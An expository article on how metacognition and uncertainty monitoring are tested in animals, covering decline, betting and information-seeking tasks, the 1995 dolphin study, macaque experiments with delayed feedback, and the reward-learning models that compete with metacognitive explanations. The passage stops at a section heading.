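# Metacognition and uncertainty monitoring in animals and language models

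## How metacognition can be tested without words

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes, such as perceiving or remembering, and using the result to control what one does. For example, a student might leave an exam question for later because she doubts her answer. In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed by experiment that people's feeling of knowing something they cannot currently recall predicts fairly well whether they will remember it. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage", according to the article on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

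Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition by asking people questions, such as how sure they are of an answer or whether they think they will remember something tomorrow. Animals and infants cannot answer such questions, but since the 1990s researchers have found ways to test them without verbal answers. According to Robert Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the first report on a nonhuman animal came in 1995 and described a bottlenosed dolphin that could decline difficult tests. Researchers have since studied macaques, apes, rats, mice, several bird species and honeybees, and have recently adapted the same tasks for language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. The results are often striking but nearly always open to dispute, because an animal that acts as if it knows when it does not know may be tracking its own state of mind,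 or it may have learned which situations tend to bring little reward.

### Monitoring and control

The usual division of the subject comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a theoretical framework for how people manage their own memories. It splits cognition into an object level, which perceives, learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of what the object level is doing. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start a process at the object level, keep it going or stop it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings no information back, so control needs monitoring to be useful.

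The same student is now revising for the exam. She monitors her learning by looking at a definition, covering it up and judging how likely she is to recall it on the day. She controls her learning by using that judgement to decide what to study, staying with the definition until the judgement reaches the mastery she wants and then moving to the next item.

People can badly misjudge what they have learned. In one of Nelson's experiments, people had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and they then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treated people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope's distortions as well as the view through it. Similarly, an animal's being confident and wrong does not show that it lacks metacognition, because it may be monitoring its own knowledge poorly.

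### Being uncertain and representing that one is uncertain

A first-order state is about the world, such as hearing a tone as high, or having so little evidence about the tone that the judgement could go either way. A second-order state is about one of the subject's own states, such as registering that one's judgement of the tone is probably wrong. A dog that has lost a trail at a fork in the path may hesitate because neither path attracts it more than the other. The hesitation shows that the dog is uncertain, but not whether anything in the dog registers the uncertainty. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) use the psychologist Josef Perner's wording for this distinction, "being in a state" and "knowing that one is in a state", and report his view that telling the two apart from behaviour is the hardest problem in the field.

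Uncertainty monitoring means registering how likely one's own judgement is to be wrong, and acting on it. Researchers disagree about how sophisticated that registering has to be, and the possibilities range from procedural to declarative metacognition. In procedural metacognition, feelings or signals of confidence guide thinking without any concept of knowledge or memory, as when a tip-of-the-tongue feeling keeps someone searching for a name. Declarative metacognition consists of thoughts that use concepts of mental states, such as "I do not know where the toy is."

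Young children's actions can reflect uncertainty that their verbal answers do not. Two- and three-year-olds will look for information they lack, or pass up a choice they are unsure of. But when children up to the age of six see that one of three familiar toys goes into a box, without seeing which, they tend to say they know what is in the box when asked. The way the question is asked may be part of the reason. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) had the question come from a partner who did not know the answer and relied on the child's advice. In one of their studies, three-year-olds then admitted ignorance on 81% of the trials where they had only partial knowledge, and on under 2% of those where they had seen the toy. Their control studies left it unclear how much of the improvement was due to the partner.

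Researchers cannot put the question to animals in words. Most now claim only procedural metacognition for them, and some reject even that label, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that first-order states are enough to explain the behaviour.

### Declining, betting and looking

A test of metacognition without words needs a primary task, a perceptual or memory test whose answers an observer can score as right or wrong. It also needs a second action that benefits the subject only if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have used three such actions.

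The oldest test that doesn't require words gives the animal a chance to decline. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) used a version of it in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*. A jay watches the experimenter put its favourite food in one of two red cups and its second favourite in a blue cup. The experimenter turns the cups over and shuffles the red ones, either once or three to four times. The jay may then lift one cup. If it has followed the food, it should lift the correct red cup. If it has lost track, it has only an even chance of finding its favourite under a red cup, but it is certain to get its second favourite by lifting the blue one. Lifting the blue cup is called the uncertainty response, or the decline or escape response.

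If the guaranteed food is a jay's second-favourite, worth a fraction *v* of its favourite, then a jay whose chance of picking the right red cup is *p* does better to decline whenever *p* is less than *v*. With two red cups, *p* is never below one half, so declining makes sense only if the guaranteed food is worth more than half as much as the favourite. Loconsole and colleagues used the second-favourite food rather than the least favourite for a similar reason, to keep the blue cup a real option.

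In a betting test the subject answers first and then stakes something on the answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace, in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, used bets of this kind with rhesus macaques. A monkey sees a photograph, has to pick it out later, and then touches one of two icons before learning whether it was right. The payoffs appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, a press release on the study. The high-risk icon wins three tokens after a correct answer and loses three after a wrong one. The low-risk icon always wins one token, and enough tokens buy food. If *p* is the monkey's chance of being right, the risky bet brings in

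3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

tokens on average, which is more than one token only when *p* is above two thirds. A monkey out to collect tokens should therefore bet high on answers it is rather sure of and low on the rest.

A third kind of test lets the subject get missing information before it chooses. In the tubes task, which Subias and colleagues describe, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, either in plain sight of the animal or behind a barrier. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Bending takes effort, so an animal that keeps track of what it has seen should look only when the barrier blocked its view. Computer versions let the subject view the item again or ask for a hint.

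The tubes task needs very little training, which is a large advantage because long training gives an animal time to learn which cues go with reward. Its weakness is response competition. The animal can look or choose at the same moment, and one that doesn't know where the food is has no strong urge to grab any tube, so it may look around by default. Hampton compares this to a rat that knows where the food is in a maze. The rat explores little because it runs straight to the food, and explaining this doesn't require crediting it with a view about its own knowledge. The jay's blue cup has the same problem.

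Experimenters can remove the competition by separating the two decisions in time. They can offer the chance to decline before the primary task appears, which requires a prospective judgement, or offer the bet after the answer, which requires a retrospective one. The drawback of the retrospective bet is that the animal can base it on how slowly or hesitantly it answered.

### Four criteria

Hampton proposed four conditions that any laboratory demonstration of metacognition should meet. In *Animal Metacognition*, a review of the decade that followed, Beran (2019) reports that many investigators adopted them.

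1. The subject does something an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency. For the student this is her exam answers, for the jay the red cup it lifts.
2. The scores vary. If the student gets everything right, nobody can find out whether her doubts fall on the right questions.
3. The subject also does a second observable thing from which one can infer monitoring or control, such as skipping a question, placing a small bet or going back to study.
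4. The experimenter checks that the two go together. Were the questions she skipped ones she really could not answer?

The check in the fourth condition is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows. For example, the experimenter can include a few memory trials with nothing to remember and see whether the subject declines them.

These four conditions are about behaviour, and Hampton says explicitly that meeting them does not establish what produces it. For example, a student could meet all four by counting pages and spending the most time on the longest chapters, if those chapters are also the hardest.

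### The two standard signs

In decline tests, meeting the fourth criterion usually means showing two patterns in the data. Subjects should decline more often as difficulty rises, choosing the blue cup more after three or four shuffles than after one. They should also be more accurate on chosen trials, where they could have declined but went ahead, than on forced trials, where they could not decline.

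If a subject scores higher on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take, that means it was declining trials on which it would have done badly. Suppose a subject has to say which of two pictures it saw earlier, and it remembers on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest. On forced trials it will score 80%, which is the 60% it remembers plus half of the remaining 40%. If it can decline trials and declines exactly those on which it has forgotten, it will score 100% on the trials it takes. If it declines the same number at random, it will still score 80%.

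Higher accuracy on chosen trials than on forced trials does not by itself show that the subject consulted its memory. Suppose half the trials have a short delay, after which the subject remembers 90% of the time and scores 95%, and half have a long delay, after which it remembers 30% of the time and scores 65%. Its overall accuracy on forced trials is 80%. If it declines every test after a long delay, its accuracy on chosen trials is 95%. It then declines more often on harder trials and scores higher on chosen ones, even though it has attended only to the length of the delay. Comparing trials with the same delay reveals this, because on short delays the subject scores 95% whether or not it had a choice. An advantage for chosen trials *within* one level of difficulty is therefore much better evidence that the subject consulted its memory than an advantage over the whole experiment.

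### Public and private cues

The length of the wait is a public cue, which an outside observer could use as easily as the subject, whereas the strength of a memory is a private cue, available only to the one who has it. Hampton explains the distinction with two questions you might be asked as a psychologist. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to retrieve it, and nobody else can do this for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can correctly say yes based only on your training and what you know of six-year-olds, and your friend could have made the same prediction.

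Experiments contain many public cues that an animal could use to decide when to decline a trial. Some belong to the task, such as two pictures that look alike or a tone close to the boundary the animal has to judge. Others come from the surroundings, such as a noise in the corridor that distracts the animal during that trial. The animal's own behaviour also provides cues. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they do not know the answer, and wrong answers tend to be slow. An animal could learn to decline after hesitating, just as it learns to press a lever when a light comes on. An associative explanation attributes the behaviour to past rewards and errors attached to stimuli, without any monitoring of the subject's own state. Computer models built on reward learning can reproduce much of the early data.

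Researchers have two main ways to check whether an animal declines tests because of public cues, such as familiar stimuli or its own hesitation. They change the stimuli and see whether the animal still declines the right tests immediately, because a habit tied to particular pictures or tones should have to be relearned. They also make the animal decide before the test begins, so that it cannot use hesitation caused by the test as a cue. Hampton argues that because animals cannot describe private cues, researchers can infer their use only by ruling out public ones, and there is no obvious limit to the possible public cues.

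The line between private and public cues is not always clear. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (2021) raises the problem of wavering between two options, which an animal can feel and an observer can see. Subias and colleagues add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so rejecting every animal result that involves a public cue could be stricter than the standard psychologists apply to humans. Learning from reward does not rule out monitoring either. An animal may learn through reward to decline a test when its memory feels weak, and Hampton sees no reason why private cues should follow different laws of learning from public ones.

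The distinction between public and private signals still matters because responding to them takes different abilities. An animal can decline tests after long waits by using a sense of time and a history of rewards, but declining when its memory is weak, before the test appears and after a wait no longer than usual, takes some access to the state of that memory. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) singles out responses to private signals because they look like thinking about thinking, whereas responses to public signals fit ordinary accounts of how animals learn about the world.

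Private cues also link these experiments to awareness. To judge, in words or not, that it is aware of something, a creature must in some way track its own states. Perceiving the world well is not enough. In experiments on "blindsight", monkeys could point to where a stimulus had been, but when given the option of reporting that there had been none, they took it. A test that an animal can decline gives it a similar chance to comment on itself. *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys* (Hampton, Engelberg and Brady, 2020) likens a monkey's taking a memory test to a person's saying "I remember", and its declining to "I forget". If the animal declines on public cues alone, the comparison fails, and the experiment gives no evidence of the self-tracking that a judgement of awareness would need.

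## The dolphin that declined difficult tones

Natua, a captive bottlenosed dolphin, was the first animal to get such a chance. J. David Smith and five colleagues published his results in 1995. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) re-examined them in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, after more than two decades of argument about what they meant.

Natua's primary task was to judge the pitch of a tone. On half the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and the right answer was "High". On the other half it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and the right answer was "Low". He answered by pressing one of two paddles. A correct answer earned food and an error brought a time-out (Ferrigno et al., 2019). A third paddle let him decline the trial. Declining earned no food, but the experimenters then gave him an easy trial.

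Some of these judgements are very easy. A tone of 1,200 Hz is nearly ten semitones (steps between neighbouring piano keys) below 2,100 Hz. But a tone of 2,099 Hz also counts as "Low", and no listener could reliably tell it from 2,100 Hz. The experimenters varied the low tones to find the point where Natua began to fail. According to *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition*, a later retrospective, this took a great many trials.

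He was very good at telling pitches apart. His threshold, where his answers changed from "Low" to "High", was about 2,080 Hz, only 1% below the "High" tone. He used the third paddle mainly around that point, most often near 2,085 Hz. This peak was probably a little below 2,100 Hz because half of all trials were exactly 2,100 Hz. A tone that sounded like 2,100 Hz usually was, so "High" was probably correct, whereas a tone that sounded very slightly lower could have been high or low.

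The 1995 team gave people the same kind of task, with two answers and an option to escape into easier trials. People escaped sparingly, on the hardest trials near their threshold, where they were unsure what they had heard. The dolphin performed almost identically.

The similarity between Natua's choices and people's is weaker evidence than it looks. We believe that people decline when they feel unsure largely because they can tell us so. The curve alone would not establish it, since any animal that fails most near its threshold and has learned to use the decline response will decline most there. Smith and colleagues complain that reward-learning models can fit the choices of a plainly conscious human as easily as those of an animal, and they conclude that the models are psychologically empty. But this also weakens the comparison with people, because if reflection and simple reward learning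 can both produce the curve, we can't tell from the curve which of them produced Natua's.

### Slowing, head-waggling and wavering

On some trials Natua also swam slowly and hesitantly, waggled his head or moved his jaw, which the task did not require. Observers rated these behaviours without knowing the pitch of the tone. A factor analysis, which looks for a common quantity behind several measurements, found one strong factor of hesitation and wavering. Scores on this factor varied with pitch in much the same way as his use of the third paddle, and were highest around the threshold.

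The third paddle had a payoff, which might explain why Natua used it. But he got no reward for hesitating and waggling his head, which also took time.

*Dolphins on the witness stand* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2003) suggested another use for such behaviour. Goldsmith and Koriat study how people decide what to report from memory, as a witness in court must. The witness retrieves an answer, judges how likely it is to be right and then decides whether to volunteer it. The judging is monitoring and the deciding is control, and the same judgement can lead to different decisions. A witness might sense that her memory of the car's colour is shaky and still answer because she wants to help. An animal that never declines a test could be like her, or it could have no sense of its own doubt, and the decline test alone can't distinguish these cases. If hesitation were a reliable measure of confidence, an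 experimenter could increase the penalty for errors and check whether the animal declines more often while hesitating just as much as before. That would separate the animal's confidence from its policy about when to act on it.

The chimpanzee study measured hesitation without a decline option. Three chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo learned to touch five pictures on a screen in a fixed order. They then saw the pictures two at a time and had to touch the earlier one first. Earlier research had shown that such pairs are harder when the pictures are neighbours in the order or come late in it. An observer watched the videos and counted how often a chimpanzee's hand paused over a picture or changed direction before the first touch.

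The chimpanzees wavered on 227 of 690 trials, and all three wavered more on the harder pairs. They were nearly always right, with two scoring at least 92% at every level of difficulty and the third at least 79%. Their wavering therefore reflected differences in difficulty that hardly showed in their errors. The computer treated either order as correct on these trials, so the chimpanzees could not have learned from its feedback which pairs to be wary of. But *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* does not claim that the animals judged their own accuracy, since they had no way to decline a trial, bet on an answer or look again.

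The most detailed record of hesitation and declining together comes from a single rhesus monkey. *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey* (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes its behaviour trial by trial as it judged whether displays were sparse or dense, with the option of declining. The trials it declined were mostly hard ones. It was slow to begin them and slow to respond, and it wavered a great deal, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty. Its wrong answers also came mostly on hard trials, but it wavered little before giving them.

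This is more informative than Natua's curve because it means the difficulty of the display alone did not determine what the monkey did. Something else that varied from trial to trial was correlated with both wavering and declining.

The explanation could still be quite simple. Suppose each display gives the monkey a noisy impression of how dense it is. A display just on the sparse side will sometimes leave an impression near the middle, where "sparse" and "dense" attract the monkey about equally, so it wavers and then declines. At other times the noise will push the impression well over to the dense side. Then only "dense" attracts the monkey, and it gives the wrong answer without wavering. This would produce all three patterns, and the monkey would need only an impression of the display, not a view about whether its own judgement was reliable.

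Hesitation is also a public cue, so Natua may simply have learned to press the third paddle whenever he slowed down. According to the chimpanzee study's account of the 1995 data, Natua often wavered shortly before he declined, which fits this explanation.

People seem to use their own hesitation too. In an analysis of 76 datasets covering 4,089 people, which the chimpanzee study cites, those who took longer to answer reported lower confidence, though the correlation was modest (−0.24 on average). In another experiment, people's reports of how strongly they had felt the urge to make an error followed their response times more closely on trials where the muscles of the wrong hand had twitched slightly. So wavering alone is no reason to dismiss an animal's choice to decline. But an animal that had only learned to press the third paddle when it wavered would be tracking a movement of its own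 body, which is much less than tracking whether it knows something.

Edward Tolman watched rats look and run back and forth before choosing a path, and in 1927 he suggested that this might serve as a behaviourist's definition of consciousness. Smith and colleagues mention the idea in connection with Natua. They say that his wavering might have expressed conscious turmoil and that researchers should look into this, but they explicitly do not assert that it did.

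### One animal and an easy next trial

Two features of the 1995 design make it hard to draw conclusions about dolphins. Natua was the only dolphin tested, so the results can't show how common his ability is. More seriously, he was rewarded for declining.

The third paddle earned no fish directly, but it led to an easy trial that almost certainly would. Suppose that after an error Natua waits on average *T* seconds for his next fish, counting the time-out and the trials he needs to earn it. Suppose that after declining he waits *d* seconds, the time it takes to get through the easy trial. If *p* is his chance of answering correctly, and a correct answer brings a fish at once, then answering costs him an average wait of (1 − *p*)*T*. Declining gets him a fish sooner when

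(1 − *p*)*T* > *d*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *d*/*T*.

For example, if *T* were 40 seconds and *d* were 15, Natua would do better to decline whenever his chance of being right was below 62.5%. With his hearing, that would happen only close to the threshold.

The dolphin could have learned when to decline from rewards and time-outs alone. Tones near 2,085 Hz led to errors, time-outs and few fish, and the third paddle let him escape those trials. On this associative explanation, he was avoiding a troublesome kind of tone without judging his own state of knowledge. Every trial required the same judgement on the same scale of pitch, so the experiment could not show whether he would have declined the right trials straight away in an unfamiliar task.

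### Can an animal learn a response to its own threshold?

Smith and colleagues reply that this objection misunderstands what a threshold is. Their argument has several steps.

1. The tones Natua declined most were only 15 Hz below the "High" tone, about an eighth of a semitone. Successive tones came about a minute apart, with other sounds and the trainer's attentions in between. They believe no known auditory system could pick out a third class of tone there, so there was no third stimulus for a third response to attach to.
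2. Someone in the shower who thinks the phone might be ringing doesn't hear a special maybe-ringing sound. She says that she doesn't know whether the phone is ringing, and what she says is about herself.
3. At the threshold the pull towards "Low" and the pull towards "High" are equal, so neither can control behaviour. The tie between them can't drive the third response either, and in many experiments that response earns nothing at all.
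4. Some higher process therefore has to step in as a referee. They take the term "controlled processes" from the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider, who used it for the more effortful processing that people need when one stimulus can call for different responses.

They also predict that nobody will ever condition a reflex, such as salivating or blinking, to the feeling of uncertainty at a threshold. They offer this prediction as a dare and say they expect to regret it.

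The first step seems right, and it defeats the simplest version of the objection, that Natua heard 2,085 Hz as a distinct tone and learned a response to it. But an associative explanation doesn't require the third response to be tied to a particular tone. Each response could have a strength between 0 and 1 that reflects how well it has been rewarded in the past. For a tone of 1,900 Hz, "Low" might have a strength of 0.95 and "High" almost none, while near the threshold errors have reduced both to 0.5. If the third response has a strength of 0.6 for every tone, it will lose to "Low" at 1,900 Hz and to "High" at 2,100 Hz, but win in between. Formal reward-learning models make this idea precise.

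This also answers the third step. The tie doesn't have to cause the dolphin to decline, because the third paddle is always moderately attractive and he chooses it only when the alternatives are weak. The point that declining often earns nothing applies to some later experiments, but not to Natua, whose third paddle led to an easily earned fish.

Smith's own earlier work points to another difficulty. In *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, Smith (2003) explained how monkeys decline memory tests by using signal detection theory, which treats a decision as dividing up an inner scale. The monkey compares a picture with its memory. It answers "there" if the match lies above an upper line, answers "not there" if it lies below a lower one, and declines if it falls between the two. The same model describes Natua's behaviour if pitch replaces memory strength. Smith rightly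 says that such a cue is abstract and very different from the light or tone of an ordinary conditioning experiment, but a response could still attach to it. The inner value also represents how high a tone seems, which makes it a first-order state.

Smith and colleagues have the person in the shower say "I don't know if the phone is ringing", a statement about herself, but she could just as naturally ask "Is that the phone?", which is a question about the phone. Natua's paddle press could correspond to either sentence.

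The challenge is hard to use as evidence, because even if nobody ever meets it, that would show only that uncertainty is a poor trigger for reflexes. Pressing the third paddle was an action Natua had learned, and it looked deliberate rather than reflexive. Animals can learn such actions from their consequences.

The best support for the fourth step comes from later experiments. In 2013 Smith and other colleagues had macaques judge whether a box on a screen was sparsely or densely filled, or decline to answer. The boxes had 60 densities, each 1.8% higher than the last. When the monkeys also had to hold something in memory, they declined much less often, but the extra load did not disrupt their "sparse" and "dense" answers. Brain scans of people doing a similar task, published in 2015, also support the fourth step. Declining was associated with activity in a wide network that included the prefrontal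 cortex, while correct answers were associated with activity in visual areas and in parts of the brain involved in learned responses.

These results count against the idea that the third response works just like the other two, but they don't yet show monitoring. A response that wins only by a narrow margin may be the easiest to disrupt. The extra effort may also go into perceiving the stimulus. A musician straining to hear whether a note is flat uses a lot of attention and working memory without thinking about her own mind.

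A stronger test would keep the animal from associating a particular stimulus with the consequences of declining it. Such a test needs many trials, and monkeys working for bits of flavoured cereal complete about ten times as many a day as a dolphin working for whole herring.

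## Macaques with delayed feedback and the reward-learning models that imitate them

A rhesus macaque named Murph completed about 3,000 trials of a task in which he judged boxes as sparse or dense. The boxes had 60 levels of density. "Sparse" was the right answer for the 30 emptiest and "dense" for the 30 fullest. A right answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a time-out. If Murph declined to answer, he got no food or feedback, and the next box appeared. He declined mostly around levels 30 and 31, where he also made most of his errors. People often show the same pattern.

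As with Natua, a history of time-outs near the boundary might be enough to explain this. Several researchers have turned that explanation into equations to test whether it can produce curves like Murph's.

### Response strengths

J. David Smith's group published such a model in 2008, aimed partly at its own experiments. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church later fitted a version of it to Murph's data in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (2015). The model has four steps.

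1. A box does not look exactly the same every time. One at level 10 might look like anything from level 8 to level 12. Call the impression it makes on a given trial *x*. The animal can respond only to *x*, because it has no access to the true level.
2. The animal keeps a record of how often it has been wrong when a box looked like *x*. Call this error rate *e*(*x*), in percent.
3. The pull towards the better of the two answers is exp(−*s* × *e*(*x*)). It equals 1 where the animal never errs and shrinks as errors become more common. The parameter *s*, the sensitivity, sets how fast it shrinks.
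4. Declining has the same pull, *t*, whatever the box looks like, because it always has the same consequence. The animal does whatever pulls hardest.

The values that best fit Murph are *s* = 0.101 and *t* = 0.108. For a fairly easy box, where he errs 5% of the time, the pull towards the right answer is about 0.60, much stronger than the pull towards declining. For a box near the boundary, where he errs 40% of the time, the pull towards either answer is below 0.02, and the pull towards declining is stronger. The pulls towards answering and declining are equal at an error rate of about 22%.

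The model predicts 180 proportions, one for each of three responses at each of 60 levels, and its average error is less than two percentage points.

### Expected payoffs

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, built a similar model from the more general principle that an animal makes whichever response has the highest expected payoff, given how it perceives the stimulus. They applied it to an experiment in which rats judged whether an interval was shorter or longer than four seconds, and could decline the test and receive half the usual food.

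Let *A* be the amount of food for a right answer and *P* the chance that the likelier of the two answers is right, given the rat's impression of the interval. *P* depends on how noisy the rat's sense of time is, which the model represents with a parameter σ. Answering earns *P* × *A* on average, and declining earns *A*/2. Because *P* is never below one half, a rat that only maximised food would have no reason to decline.

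The rats did decline. Jozefowiez and colleagues explain this by risk aversion: many animals prefer a certain two units of food to a gamble between one and three. Their model raises each amount of food to a power *c*, which is below 1 for an animal that dislikes risk. Declining then wins when

*P* × *A*^*c* < (*A*/2)^*c*, which is the same as *P* < (1/2)^*c*.

The best value of *c* for the rats was 0.46, so a simulated rat declines whenever its better answer has less than about a 73% chance of being right.

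This model declines more often on harder intervals and scores higher on chosen trials than on forced ones, although nothing in it represents the rat's own mind. But the real rats declined easy intervals more often than the simulated rats did. They also did better on chosen trials only at the hardest intervals, whereas the model predicts an advantage at all of them. Jozefowiez and colleagues note that, ironically, their model has better metacognition than the rats by this standard.

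### A worked example

A smaller model shows where the two standard signs come from. The boundary between "sparse" and "dense" is at 0. Each stimulus has a true value, and the animal's impression *x* is that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining. Before each trial, every stimulus value is equally likely.

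Given an impression *x*, the chance that the stimulus really lies on the same side of the boundary as *x* is Φ(|*x*|), where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Answering therefore pays, on average,

Φ(|*x*|) − [1 − Φ(|*x*|)] = 2Φ(|*x*|) − 1.

This is less than 0.3 when Φ(|*x*|) is below 0.65, which happens when |*x*| is below about 0.385. The best rule is to decline whenever the impression falls between −0.385 and 0.385.

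When a stimulus's true value is 0.5, the correct answer is "dense". The noisy impression is above 0.385 on 54.6% of trials, and the animal answers correctly. On 18.8% of trials the impression is below −0.385, and the animal wrongly answers "sparse". It declines the other 26.6% and is right on 74% of the trials it takes. If it cannot decline, it answers "dense" whenever the impression is above 0 and is right 69% of the time.

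| True value | Declined | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 69% | 74% |
| 1 | 19% | 84% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% | 99% |

The simulated animal declines more trials as the task gets harder and does better on the trials it chooses to take, using only its impression of the box.

The advantage also appears within each row, where every trial has the same stimulus. Comparing trials of equal difficulty identifies an animal that relies only on the delay, but it is much less useful in a perceptual task. Identical boxes can look different from trial to trial, and the animal can decline those that look borderline. The animal's impression of the box is a private cue, but like Natua's impression of pitch, it is a first-order state.

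### Declining for nothing

These models need a history of rewards, and researchers have tried several ways to remove it. The easiest part to remove is the food given for declining a trial. In *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006) had monkeys judge whether an array had fewer or more dots than a central number between 3 and 7. The central number changed daily and the monkeys never saw it. Declining only moved them on to the next trial. The monkeys made the most errors on the numbers next to the central one, and they declined those trials most often.

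Jozefowiez and colleagues object to removing the food reward for declining a test, because they think even a creature with perfect metacognition would then have no reason to decline. Suppose someone offers you a test that pays 100 dollars if you pass and nothing if you fail or decline. Taking it makes sense even if you know that you don't know the answer.

This is true of their example, which has no penalty for errors, but the monkeys got time-outs. If a right answer is worth 1 and an error is worth −*L*, then declining for nothing is the better choice when the chance of being right is below *L*/(1 + *L*). When *L* is 1, the cut-off is one half, so an animal with two possible answers would never decline. When *L* is 2, the cut-off is two thirds. Macaques could therefore learn from time-outs alone to decline the hardest trials. Murph got nothing for declining either, and the response-strength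 model still fits him.

### Feedback at the end of a block

A more drastic approach is to stop the animal from finding out which of its answers were wrong. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) gave people and two macaques trials in blocks and held back all feedback until the end of each block. The animals then received their food and time-outs in scrambled order. For example, a monkey that got one of four trials wrong would receive three pieces of food and one time-out, with nothing to show which answer the time-out was for. The team later used new discriminations on which the animals had never had feedback after single trials.

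People still declined the hard trials, and so did one of the two monkeys.

Scrambling the feedback makes it hard, but not impossible in principle, to learn which answers tend to be wrong. Blocks with a hard trial bring slightly less food on average than blocks without one, so an animal that blamed every answer in a bad block equally would slowly learn to avoid the answers that are often wrong. The successful monkey's choices are evidence against this explanation. The task had 41 densities with the boundary at level 21, but he switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about level 16. He declined equally often at level 12, where 92% of his answers were right, and at level 20, where only 22% were. If he had been tracking his errors by any route, he would have declined much more often at level 20. When Smith's group fitted their reward-history model to his choices in 2008, the fit was off by about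 five percentage points on average.

So this monkey was not declining on the basis of his past errors. It is less clear that he was monitoring his own accuracy, because at level 20 he was wrong on most of the trials he took and seems not to have noticed. His choices are compatible with two explanations. He may have monitored his doubts but put the boundary between sparse and dense in the wrong place, which could have left him confident in wrong answers. Or he may have learned roughly what sparse and dense boxes look like and declined the ones that looked like neither.

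In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) delayed and rearranged feedback while giving people and monkeys a series of different judgement tasks, so that a habit learned in one would be of little use in the next. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. The researchers argued that this ruled out associative learning and pointed to a process that monitors decisions.

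### New problems and changing risks

Another way to rule out a history with particular stimuli is to use stimuli the animal has never seen. In 2006 David Washburn, Smith and Wendy Shields showed macaques pairs of new shapes, one of which was rewarded, for six trials in a row. A monkey could pick a shape or use the uncertainty response to get a hint. The monkeys used that response more on the first trial of a problem, when they could not yet know the answer, than on the next five. But newness is itself a public cue, and a monkey could learn over many problems to use the uncertainty response whenever the shapes are unfamiliar.

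In most of these experiments the food and time-outs stay the same for thousands of trials, so an animal has plenty of time to form fixed habits. Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014) objected in *Cashing Out* that this gives animals no chance to show flexibility. When they varied the risk from trial to trial, both macaques and people used the uncertainty response flexibly.

In the worked example, a flexible animal should adjust when it declines to match the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 1, it should decline when |*x*| is below 0.385. If the penalty is 3 and everything else stays the same, it needs an 82.5% chance of being right before answering is worthwhile, so it should decline when |*x*| is below about 0.93. It should therefore answer a box that gives an impression of 0.6 when the penalty is 1 and decline the same box when the penalty is 3. An animal relying on a habit tied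 only to the look of the box would respond the same way in both cases.

A model like that of Jozefowiez and colleagues can account for this result because it uses expected payoffs, so the animal's cut-offs move if it can tell how much is at stake. The result therefore counts against fixed habits, but an animal could also produce it by weighing payoffs without monitoring itself.

### How a reward learner can do without feedback on hard trials

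*Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (Le Pelley, 2012) is the most direct challenge to the delayed-feedback experiments. It uses a simple reinforcement-learning model, in which each pairing of a stimulus with a response has a value, and every outcome moves that value a little towards what the animal received. The model reproduced the key findings of Couchman and colleagues, along with several others that researchers had thought associative models could not explain.

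Reward-learning models can imitate the monkeys even though the monkeys had no immediate feedback on hard trials, because they did have it on easier ones. An animal that learns what to do with easy stimuli will tend to respond to similar stimuli in the same way, only less strongly. Psychologists call this generalisation, and it can extend learned values to stimuli on which the animal has never had feedback.

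As a simplified example, suppose a monkey learns with immediate feedback that "sparse" is rewarded at −2 and "dense" at 2. Its tendency to give each answer has a strength of 1 at that answer's training point and falls exponentially with distance, to exp(−*d*) at a distance *d*. At 1, one step from the "dense" training point, the strength of "dense" is 0.37. At 0, two steps from both training points, the strength of each answer is 0.14. If declining has a constant strength of 0.3, the monkey will answer "dense" at 1 and decline at 0. It will decline the first time it sees a stimulus at 0, before it has made any errors or received any time-outs there.

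Generalisation might also explain the 2006 macaque's puzzling behaviour. If his tendency to answer "sparse" faded faster across density levels than his tendency to answer "dense", the two would be equal at a point on the sparse side of the true boundary, such as level 16, and he would decline around that point. Because feedback came only at the end of each block, little would correct him. Smith's group considered such an asymmetry in 2008 and replied that anyone who proposes it should explain why the animal would have it. That is fair, since one can always add an asymmetry after seeing the data.

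Le Pelley established that delaying the feedback on hard trials does not by itself exclude reward learning. But a model that reproduces the monkeys' choices cannot show whether they learned this way.

### What a good fit proves

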